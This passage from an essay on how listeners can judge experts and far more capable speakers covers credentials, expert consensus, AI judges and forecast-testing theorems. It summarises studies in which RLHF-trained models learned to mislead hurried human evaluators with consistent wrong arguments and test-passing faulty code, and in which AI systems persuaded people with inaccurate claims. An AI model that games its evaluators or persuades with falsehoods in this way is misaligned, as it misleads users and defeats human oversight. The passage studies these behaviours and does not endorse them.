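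Levy bases his argument on "epistemic trespassing", philosophers' term for an expert's attempt to settle a question in someone else's field. A person who can reliably assess how viruses evolve is usually not competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Trespassers are much less reliable than the field's own experts, so learning that a judgment came from trespassing is a reason to distrust it. Levy then argues that a novice who picks a side in a lasting expert dispute is also trespassing, with even less preparation. The novice needs to understand the subject to tell a sound rebuttal from a merely smooth one, and Levy thinks that using each of Goldman's other kinds of evidence takes similar knowledge.

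In Levy's view, people actually decide whom to believe by extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities comes to trust the people and claims that the universities endorse. A climate sceptic does the same from a different starting point, and has usually checked credentials and funding no less carefully than anyone else, so telling him to apply Goldman's list more carefully won't help. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be useful advice, but he thinks it is correct.

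Levy would rather change the environment in which people decide whom to trust. When cities grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and commercial regulation. He wants similar institutions to make reliable news sources and real experts easier to find. He concedes that this will be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

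Levy's pessimism fits lasting public disputes better than it fits expert disagreement in general. Disputes that a simple sign can settle tend to end, so the ones that last are those where simple signs have failed. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses may never have tried the simple signs, and they may still work for him. Levy also sets a high standard by asking whether the signs can show that one person trusts well and another badly. A listener who has to act can use much weaker evidence, even a method that is right 58% of the time, provided it really is better than chance.

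### Does truth give an argument any advantage?

Experiments can measure how much better than chance a listener is at telling true claims from false ones. They have to separate this from the speaker's persuasiveness, because a persuasive speaker isn't necessarily wrong. A speaker who convinces a listener of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones is very persuasive, but the fact that the listener is convinced is still good evidence that a claim is true.

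In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether people accept wrong answers more or less often after a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used automatic substitutes. They scored the answers with another model that had learned to predict people's preferences. They scored the programs by whether they passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

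Real people then judged the results without knowing which answers came from a trained model. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for the answers and 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness barely rose. People approved 70.2% of the model's wrong answers, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. In another version, where the substitute had learned from ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

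The trained models had become better at the things people checked. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The coding model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

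When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from rewarding answers that look right to a hurried judge. The models were small even for 2024, and the programming result is based on ten students and is barely statistically significant.

Later experiments used much more capable speakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

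The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI systems outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and, in the third experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

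In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find out why. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI's lead over them disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12.

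Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the persuasion, because the limits also changed length and speed, and listeners may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

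Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

The factual claims are better evidence of whether truth has an advantage than the size of these shifts, because a change of opinion about a policy isn't simply right or wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and just as strongly to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. In conversations like these, true claims seem to have had little or no advantage.

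The results also weaken Goldman's indirect route. A quick, full reply can suggest that a human speaker has thought about the subject before, but an AI system replies quickly and fully whether or not it is right. Unanswered arguments become harder to interpret too, because a person who needs a minute and a half to write 54 words can't respond to 37 claims in a short exchange and may leave most of them unanswered only for lack of time.

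### When the listener is also an AI system

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges of other models' answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges that can process both pictures and text. Each judge saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The main set had 84 correct answers and 96 incorrect ones. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation that came with it.

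This is a more direct test of truth's advantage, because every answer was either right or wrong and the judge could see the evidence. The last column of the table is the average share of correct answers that the 14 judges accepted, divided by the average share of incorrect answers they accepted.

| Explanation with the answer | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
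|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | 1.33 |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | 1.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% | 1.24 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | 1.25 |

Correct answers had a small advantage in every row. Explanations made judges more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, without clearly changing how well they told the two apart. As a result, a judge's acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. Rejection became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong, because judges were now rejecting answers despite a plausible case for them. Its likelihood ratio rose from about 1.8 to about 2.4.

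The researchers tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, and on average technique made no difference. The arguments with the most persuasive rhetoric misled judges no more than the plainest ones did. Judges seem to have been swayed by whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it.

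Judges could be misled even about questions they could answer. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, they gave the right answer 93.2% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers presented alone, but only 77% of those presented with a persuasive argument. The effect varied widely between models. On the main set, the eight open-source judges became about 20 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers, while two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject them.

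Cai and colleagues also tried several ways of protecting the judges. Two worked best. Compared with giving judges explanations and no protection, telling a judge to decide conservatively raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25%, although it slightly lowered the rate for one model. Telling a judge to answer the question itself before judging the proposed answer raised the rate by 13%. A human listener can use both methods, but the second requires enough knowledge to attempt the question, which a listener who needs a far more capable speaker often doesn't have.

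## Relying on credentials and agreement among experts

A listener who can't work through a question himself can ask what experts believe. Their opinion is often good evidence, because they have usually seen more of the facts and already made many of the possible mistakes. In a public discussion in 2018, Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how far to rely on it. Lewis, a former doctor, argued that people should move their opinions towards an idealised expert consensus and give their own impressions no more weight than those of anyone equally well informed. For example, a reader who finds a surprising claim in a textbook is more likely to have misunderstood it than to have caught an error. Habryka, who had researched the design of online discussion platforms, accepted much of this in principle. But he pointed out that people first have to decide who the experts are, and that a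 group whose members all defer to one another can end up sharing a mistake.

People give scientists more credit than some other authorities, even for meaningless statements. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to read two short texts that a website had assembled from New Age buzzwords. One text was attributed to a supposed authority in particle physics, pictured as a man in a suit against a chalkboard of equations, and the other to a supposed spiritual authority, pictured as a man in robes against a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which text went with which man across participants, so any overall difference in ratings had to come from the source.

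Participants rated credibility on a seven-point scale, and the scientist's text scored an average of 0.70 points higher than the guru's (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79), or about 0.4 standard deviations. The scientist's text was rated higher in all 24 countries. About 76% of participants rated it at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. The gap was smaller among religious people, but even highly religious participants found the scientist more credible.

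The typical answer was the midpoint, which may only mean "I can't tell". Since every text had a source, the experiment also can't show whether the scientist raised the ratings or the guru lowered them. Preferring the scientist is reasonable, because a reader who can't make sense of a text has only the source to go on, and scientists probably say more true things about the world than gurus do. The result is still useful to anyone who wants to pass off nonsense, since a suit and some equations are easy to get.

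### When an argument replaces authority

A doctor's belief that a patient's arm is broken is evidence of a break, because breaks show up on X-rays and doctors can read X-rays. But someone who reads the same X-ray equally well learns nothing more from hearing what the doctor concluded from it. In the language of probability theory, the X-ray "screens off" the doctor's opinion:

P(broken | X-ray and doctor's opinion) = P(broken | X-ray)

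Many people think that argument screens off authority in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's belief in a claim suggests that there is a good argument for it. A listener who has the argument and has judged it correctly no longer needs to rely on the expert's belief. For example, a valid proof from a schoolchild deserves as much belief as the same proof from a professor.

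This is partly right, but it assumes that the listener can judge the argument. Even a competent listener may not know about contrary evidence that the argument omits, or may lack the experience to see that a step is weaker than it looks, so an expert's opinion is still of some use to him. For a listener who can't judge the argument at all, like a patient who can't read his own X-ray, seeing the argument doesn't reduce the value of the expert's opinion.

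### The credential regress

Before relying on a doctor, a listener needs some reason to think the doctor is qualified, and usually looks for a credential. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Examiners certify students who have mastered the methods the examiners consider fundamental and who accept what the examiners take to be the basic facts. So a diploma is only as reliable as the examiners' knowledge. A school of phrenology could have examined its students strictly and still produced no experts.

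A listener who relies on a speaker's credentials needs a reason to trust the examiners who granted them. If that reason is their own diplomas, he needs a reason to trust whoever examined them, and so on. It doesn't help if the chain loops back on itself, since two worthless institutes can accredit each other.

Goldman's solution is to find some experts whose success outsiders can see, such as astronomers whose eclipses arrive on the predicted day. People whom those experts train or vouch for probably share some of their ability. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, applies similar reasoning to whole professions. He can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about aeroplanes, but he knows that aeroplanes rarely crash. That gives him reason to trust the profession's standards, and therefore the licence it gives to an individual engineer.

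A chain of trust becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of four links is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be sound only about 66% of the time.

### Two failures of gatekeeping

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American cultural studies journal. He claimed that physical reality was a social and linguistic construct and that developments in quantum gravity supported progressive politics. He had filled the article with nonsense about physics and mathematics, and he revealed the hoax in a magazine soon afterwards. The journal didn't use outside reviewers at the time, and its editors hadn't asked a physicist to read the article. They later said they had taken it for a sincere attempt by a professional scientist to find support in postmodern philosophy.

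The hoax shows that these editors accepted claims they couldn't assess, partly because of who was making them. Sokal's credentials were genuine, but credentials are evidence of what someone knows and only weak evidence of whether he is being honest. The hoax doesn't show that cultural studies is an empty field, or that peer review fails, since the article wasn't peer reviewed. A listener can't judge what publication in a field's journals is worth without knowing how often they accept good work and how often they accept nonsense, and a single acceptance doesn't establish either rate.

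Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who had presented science programmes on French television, published several peer-reviewed papers about the origin of the universe in physics journals in 2001 and 2002. Both also received doctorates from the University of Burgundy. In late 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the papers were a hoax. The brothers insisted that they were serious, but many specialists who then read the papers closely found technical terms strung together without a coherent argument. One of the journals, *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, conceded that the paper it had published fell below its standards.

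In this case specialists had reviewed papers in their own subject and approved them. Igor's doctorate also rested partly on the judgment of journal referees, because his supervisor had agreed that he could have it if he published three peer-reviewed papers. An outsider who treated the brothers' degrees and publications as separate support would therefore have counted the referees' mistake twice.

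The case casts more doubt on the routine checks in physics than on physics itself. Other physicists could tell something was wrong once they had a reason to look closely. A busy referee often doesn't look that closely, and an outsider who sees only that a paper was published in a journal can't tell how carefully anyone read it.

### Counting the experts who agree

One careless referee matters less if many experts agree. But a listener has to decide which experts to count, and that choice can determine the answer. Someone with a preferred answer can keep adjusting the group until it agrees with them. Lewis gives the example of whether God exists. By his account, theologians say yes, philosophers in general lean towards no, and philosophers who specialise in religion lean towards yes, at least in the United States. Specialists normally deserve more weight, but people who are already religious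 may be more likely to specialise in religion.

Even with the right group, the value of agreement depends on whether the experts formed their opinions independently. Suppose each expert answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so that an expert's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. If ten experts independently say "yes", the ratios multiply to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the ratio is still 7 to 3.

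| Who says the claim is true | Odds, starting from even | Chance of truth, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 7 to 3 | about 2% |
| Ten independent experts | about 4,800 to 1 | about 98% |
| One expert and nine who repeat him | 7 to 3 | about 2% |

Goldman argues against the idea that a novice should simply side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing from hearing them as well. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

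A follower doesn't have to be perfectly obedient to be useless as evidence. Call the leader X and the follower Y. In Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement adds nothing if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) = P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

Whether Y agrees with X 80% of the time or 40%, the ratio is 1 as long as the figure is the same for X's true beliefs and X's false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y instead agrees with 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, the ratio is 1.5. Starting from even odds, X's opinion and Y's agreement together then give odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78%, compared with 70% for X's opinion alone.

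Goldman describes two ways Y can come to discriminate. Y can reach the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment does. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, Y has some chance of catching a mistake X missed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third person, even if they never influence each other. A shared interest can also lead experts to the same conclusion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

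The two groups may have studied different drugs. But suppose the drugs were similar and the non-profit analyses were right, so that 38 drugs out of 100 deserved an unfavourable conclusion. The company-funded analysts would have reached unfavourable conclusions about at most five of the 100, so they would have missed at least 33 of the 38, or 87%. A company-funded analysis without an unfavourable conclusion would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.15 in favour of the drug. Ten such analyses would look like a consensus, but because the same interest lay behind all of them, the other nine might add little to the first.

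A minority of experts can therefore have the better evidence. Suppose three experts independently conclude that a claim is true, while eight say it is false, but seven of those eight are just repeating the other one. The eight then count as one independent opinion, which cancels one of the three. The remaining two give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the claim is true. Goldman says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

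### Can followers add evidence?

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he argues that what he calls Goldman's "non-independence principle", which underlies the claim that followers add nothing, is not true in general. In his view, Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and the examples that make the principle seem plausible are unconvincing.

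Blind followers can add evidence, because their choice of leader can be informative. Suppose a town has two doctors, one right about 90% of diagnoses and the other about 50%, and a newcomer doesn't know which is which. Ten residents have each seen how a few friends fared, and on that basis each independently has a 70% chance of picking the better doctor. Nine of them pick Dr A, and from then on they believe whatever she says.

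Dr A now gives the newcomer a diagnosis. Before hearing about the residents, he should have been 70% confident in it, the average of 90% and 50%. The residents haven't examined him and would have agreed with Dr A whatever she said. But their choice makes the odds about 880 to 1 that she is the better doctor, so his confidence should rise to almost 90%. More residents following her can't raise it above 90%, because they would repeat all her mistakes.

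These followers aren't non-discriminating reflectors in Goldman's sense. From the newcomer's point of view, they are more likely to side with Dr A when her diagnosis is true, because a true diagnosis is more likely to come from the better doctor and the better doctor attracts more followers. Goldman's formula therefore still holds, but it doesn't cover everyone we would naturally call a follower. He is right about a sect whose members were born into it, and about any leader whose reliability the listener already knows. But as Coady rightly points out, a listener can't dismiss people just because they took their opinions from someone else, since they may have had good reasons for choosing that person.

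The doctor's popularity would be worth much less as evidence if the residents had copied one another. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady uses research on cascades to show what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle. Suppose the residents choose one at a time, and each can see the earlier choices. The first resident follows her own evidence. The second does the same, because if his evidence conflicts with hers, the two balance and he may as well trust his own. If both choose Dr A, the third resident should choose her too, even if his own evidence favours Dr B, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after him is in the same position.

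A thousand people may then choose Dr A, but their choices reflect only the first two residents' evidence. The odds that she is the better doctor stay at 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%, however many more patients choose her. Each later patient acted sensibly, but their own evidence never reached anyone else, which is the danger Habryka saw in a community where everyone defers. Something similar can happen with the guru effect, when readers take other people's persistence with an obscure book as a sign that it is deep.

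### Many copies of one AI model

A listener who doubts an AI model's answer can ask the same model again, or ask a thousand copies of it. The copies have the same learned parameters, so they tend to share misconceptions. Their answers can still differ, because models usually generate text partly at random.

In a simple version with yes-or-no questions, each copy of the model has a 90% chance of giving the right answer on 70% of the questions, and a 90% chance of giving the wrong answer on the other 30%. A single copy is then right 66% of the time. When ten copies all agree, they are right 70% of the time, and the figure is the same for a thousand copies. If ten independent experts who were each right 66% of the time all agreed, the odds that they were right would be about 760 to 1.

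Asking again once or twice is therefore worthwhile because it removes occasional slips, but not errors that the copies share. Having one copy review another has the same limit, unless the copies are better at spotting the mistake than at avoiding it.

Agreement among copies of a model can provide more evidence if they reach their answers by different routes. If one copy runs a program to get a number and another finds the same number in an official record, a misconception in the model is less likely to explain the match. But the listener has to know that the copies did these things. Models from different companies may be more independent than copies are, but developers train them on much of the same text, so agreement among ten models shouldn't be counted as agreement among ten independent experts either.

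### Cognitive islands

In some fields, outsiders can't see whether experts succeed, so a listener can't base his trust on their success. Nguyen calls these fields "subtle." He says, for example, that he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. He calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Anyone can test a self-described axe-thrower, for instance, by handing him an axe and pointing at a target.

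A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nguyen can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work, so he can trust the engineers and, through them, the physicists. A subtle field with no such links is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise expertise. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and the arts, and perhaps philosophy. Other fields, such as high-end finance, may come close. He mentions the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that outsiders' difficulty in checking high-end finance helps to explain the mortgage crash.

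Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, argued that moral experts are useless as advisers because only other moral experts can recognise them, and those people don't need the advice. Socrates raised the same problem about doctors, but a patient can at least see that a fever has gone, and moral advice has no such visible result. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice and that experts need advice too. An expert may know that he tends to misjudge one kind of situation, for example, and rely there on a friend who has shown good judgment in all the other kinds.

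He also describes how someone on an island could recognise a person better than himself, which seems impossible if he can only check whether that person agrees with him. In one case, an academic adviser keeps challenging the islander's considered views with new arguments, and he usually finds them better than his own after thinking them over. In another, a friend points out details in a painting that he had missed but can see once she mentions them. In both cases, he recognises insights that he couldn't have produced himself.

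The method depends on the listener already having fairly good judgment. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a wise moral adviser will probably choose one who makes him worse, and that adviser's influence will then distort his next choice of adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. The method also leaves no neutral way to settle disputes, since people with opposed moral views will recognise different experts.

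### A speaker beyond every expert

If a speaker surpasses every available expert, nobody is qualified to grant a credential that covers the speaker's most advanced claims. Experts can still test the speaker on what they themselves know. A perfect score would show that the speaker had reached their level, but not how reliable the speaker is beyond it.

Experts might instead study the speaker's argument and report whether it convinces them. Goldman's condition applies to them too, and the more false claims a speaker can persuade them of, the weaker the evidence their endorsement provides. Consulting more experts won't help if the same argument misleads them all. The adviser in Nguyen's example, whose arguments always seem better on reflection, could be wiser or just very persuasive.

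Experts' rejections become less reliable too, because an insight beyond their level may look like a mistake, as AlphaGo's move 37 did to professional commentators. Experts may also disagree with each other, as they have over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory.

If a speaker's claims hold up where experts can check them, a listener could try trusting the claims that experts can't check, much as Nguyen trusts his friend's judgment on things Nguyen can't judge himself. This is reasonable when the speaker is honest and uses the same abilities for both kinds of claim. But a deceiver can save his lies for claims that experts can't check.

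Nguyen's links between fields can work even if no one understands the speaker. For example, if engineers use a new theory they can't follow to build a working machine that the old theories rule out, an outsider has some reason to believe the theory.

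## Asking for predictions that could fail

A listener who can't judge a theory can sometimes see whether it works by asking the speaker to predict something the listener will be able to observe. In Goldman's example, an astronomer says in the year 2000 that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a certain day in 2130. The statement is esoteric at first, because ordinary people can only guess whether it is true. It becomes exoteric on that day, when anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check.

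A correct prediction is strong evidence if a speaker of nonsense would probably have got it wrong. Suppose a listener knows only that his town will see one eclipse in the next 1,000 days. A real astronomer names the right day, while a guesser has one chance in 1,000 of doing so. Naming the right day therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises a 1% chance that the speaker understands eclipses to about 91%. It is weaker evidence for the speaker's other claims, because someone who copied the day from an almanac would be just as accurate, and even a real astronomer might add that the eclipse foretells a war.

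The philosopher Karl Popper stressed what people can learn from failure. *The Cost of Information* (2018) discusses his famous example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can disprove it. Similarly, an astronomer who names the day of an eclipse risks being refuted by a clear day without one.

Most forecasts about weather, economies and elections are probabilities, and a single event can't refute a probability. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether someone who forecast a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rained. To judge the forecaster, a listener has to collect many forecasts and decide which results would be too improbable to accept. Economists who study such tests have found that a speaker who knows how the test works can often pass it while knowing nothing about the subject. They call such a speaker an "uninformed expert",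 and they call a test "manipulable" if he can pass it with high probability whatever happens.

### How to fake calibration

The usual test of probability forecasts is calibration. The listener takes the days when a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, checks whether it rained on about 70% of them, and does the same for every other probability the forecaster used. The test can expose people who are wrong in good faith. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time.

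Good calibration alone is weak evidence of insight. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first would help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

The second forecaster had to know that it rains on half of all days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a simpler test that a forecaster can pass without knowing even that. The test compares his average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. He says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts have been too low on average, and 0% whenever they have been too high. After 100 days, his average forecast differs from the true frequency by half a percentage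 point, whatever the weather. He can pass even if it was dry every time he said 100% and wet every time he said 0%.

A calibration test would catch him, because it checks the days on which he said 100% separately. A forecaster who follows any fixed rule can fail such a test, since it might rain on exactly the days when he puts the chance of rain below 50%. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can come as close to perfect calibration as he likes. One day, for example, he might roll a die and say 70% if it shows a one or a two and 50% otherwise. This works whatever pattern the weather follows, even if it depends on his earlier forecasts, because it can't depend on a die he hasn't rolled yet.

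A listener can add more checks. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always says 50%. He fails if the listener checks only the odd-numbered days. If instead two dry days are always followed by two wet ones, he passes that check but fails if the listener checks only the days that follow two dry days. Even an endless list of checks can fail to solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a proof that some randomized forecasting method will eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

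A speaker who does know the truth can mislead a listener and still be well calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses how an expert can do this to serve her own aims. For example, an adviser might know which 30 of 100 new companies will succeed, and earn a fee each time her client invests. The client invests whenever she puts the chance of success at 50% or more. If she is honest, she earns 30 fees. Instead, she gives a 50% chance to the 30 good companies and 30 of the bad ones, and 0% to the other 40. Half of the companies she rated at 50% succeed and none of those she rated at 0% do, so she is perfectly calibrated, and she earns 60 fees.

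### A theorem about every fair test

Calibration might just be a poor test. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem is far more general. His theorem covers every test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and is fair to true experts. A fair test passes anyone who reports the true probabilities with a chance of at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. The number ε is the largest risk of rejecting a true expert that the tester will accept, often 5%. The theorem says:

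Suppose a test of forecasts passes a true expert with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. Then an uninformed expert can choose forecasts at random in a way that gives him at least the same 1 − ε probability of passing, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

(Some versions promise him only a probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes.) The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent who controls the outcomes:

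1. The opponent chooses a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster chooses forecasts. He wins if he passes the test, and she wins if he fails.
2. Suppose she has to announce her strategy first. She may draw the sequence at random, but then she has to announce the probability of each sequence.
3. The forecaster simply reports those probabilities. They are the true ones, so he is now a true expert and passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
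4. He therefore has a good reply to anything she could announce. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, it makes no difference in a game like this who announces first, provided that both players may randomise. So he must also have a random strategy that he could announce first and still pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever she did.
5. A strategy that works against every possible opponent also works against the real weather or the real economy, so he doesn't need to know anything about either.

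Two coin tosses are enough to see this happen. There are four possible sequences: HH, HT, TH and TT. The coin may be biased, and the second toss may depend on the first. The speaker gives each sequence a probability, and the test rejects him if the sequence he ranked lowest occurs. (If several tie for lowest, he has to pick one of them.)

The lowest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/4, so a true expert passes at least 3/4 of the time. Someone who knows nothing can pick a sequence at random, give it 10%, and give each of the others 30%. Whichever sequence occurs, there is a 1/4 chance that he picked it, so he also passes 3/4 of the time.

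| True probabilities of HH, HT, TH, TT | True expert passes | Uninformed expert passes |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 75% |

The true expert and the uninformed one have the same guaranteed minimum chance of passing, but the true expert often does better. A pass is therefore some evidence of knowledge, with a likelihood ratio of up to 1/0.75, or about 1.3. For any fair test, the ratio can't be more than about 1/(1 − ε). If ε is 5%, the limit is about 1.05, so a pass barely raises a 1% chance that the speaker is an expert. A failure can be stronger evidence, but an uninformed expert who plays well rarely fails such a test.

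Repeating the test doesn't help, because a series of short tests is itself one long test, and the theorem applies to it too. If the listener demands ten passes in a row on the two-toss test, the uninformed expert succeeds about 6% of the time, but so does a true expert when the coin is fair.

The listener could instead ask the speaker to beat a simple benchmark. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that a speaker passes if his forecast gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin tossed ten times, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An uninformed speaker can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. He fails only if the sequence he picked occurs, so he passes 99.9% of the time.

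Keeping the test secret helps only if the speaker misjudges which tests the listener is likely to use. If the speaker knows the odds of each test, he can treat the secret test as a lottery over known tests, and the theorem applies to the lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, give an example with two periods. A speaker who correctly anticipates the tester can guarantee himself nearly a 3/8 chance of passing. If the tester anticipates him, he can guarantee at most 1/4. But a listener shouldn't expect to outguess a far more capable speaker.

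### Why the eclipse still counts

People who know nothing about astronomy can't keep naming the right days for eclipses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the eclipse test isn't fair in Sandroni's sense. If eclipses came at random, a true expert could say only that each of the next 1,000 days was equally likely, and a listener who insisted on a single day would reject him 999 times out of 1,000.

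This strictness does little harm in astronomy, where experts can be nearly certain. In economics, it would exclude almost everyone worth hearing, because even the best forecasters can offer only probabilities. A less drastic approach is to rule out some possibilities and stay open to the rest. Suppose the listener knows that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and asks the speaker which it is. After enough tosses, the listener can tell whether the speaker was right, and an uninformed expert can guarantee only about a 50% chance of passing. He can't use his strategy from the proof, where he reported a mixture of two coins when an opponent chose between them at random, because this test doesn't allow mixtures.

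Pomatto worked out which restrictions on theories make a good test possible. Roughly, some average of the permitted theories must give forecasts very different from those of any single theory. The best test then compares the speaker's forecasts with those of an imaginary forecaster who starts undecided between the theories and learns from the data.

The restriction doesn't have to be severe. Olszewski and Sandroni exclude only theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. To pass, a speaker must have given the actual sequence of outcomes a probability many times higher than it would have under a fair coin. With enough data, a true expert will almost certainly pass, while an uninformed one can't guarantee himself more than a small chance of passing. But the test automatically rejects a speaker who correctly says that a market is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

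Other restrictions don't help with finite data. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, consider processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, such as repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Even if everyone knows that the process is of this kind, every finite fair test remains manipulable. They found a test that works, but it requires an infinite record, which no listener has.

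A tester can also start with prior beliefs about which theories are likely. In a 2011 paper by Colin Stewart, which Pomatto summarises, the tester compares the speaker's forecasts with the ones her own beliefs imply. Her judgment of the speaker therefore depends on how good her own forecasts are. If she keeps expecting rain throughout a dry month, someone who says 50% every day will look like an expert.

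All these methods require the listener to know something about the subject already. A far less capable listener may rule out the true theory by mistake, especially if it is surprising.

### Asking about events that never happened

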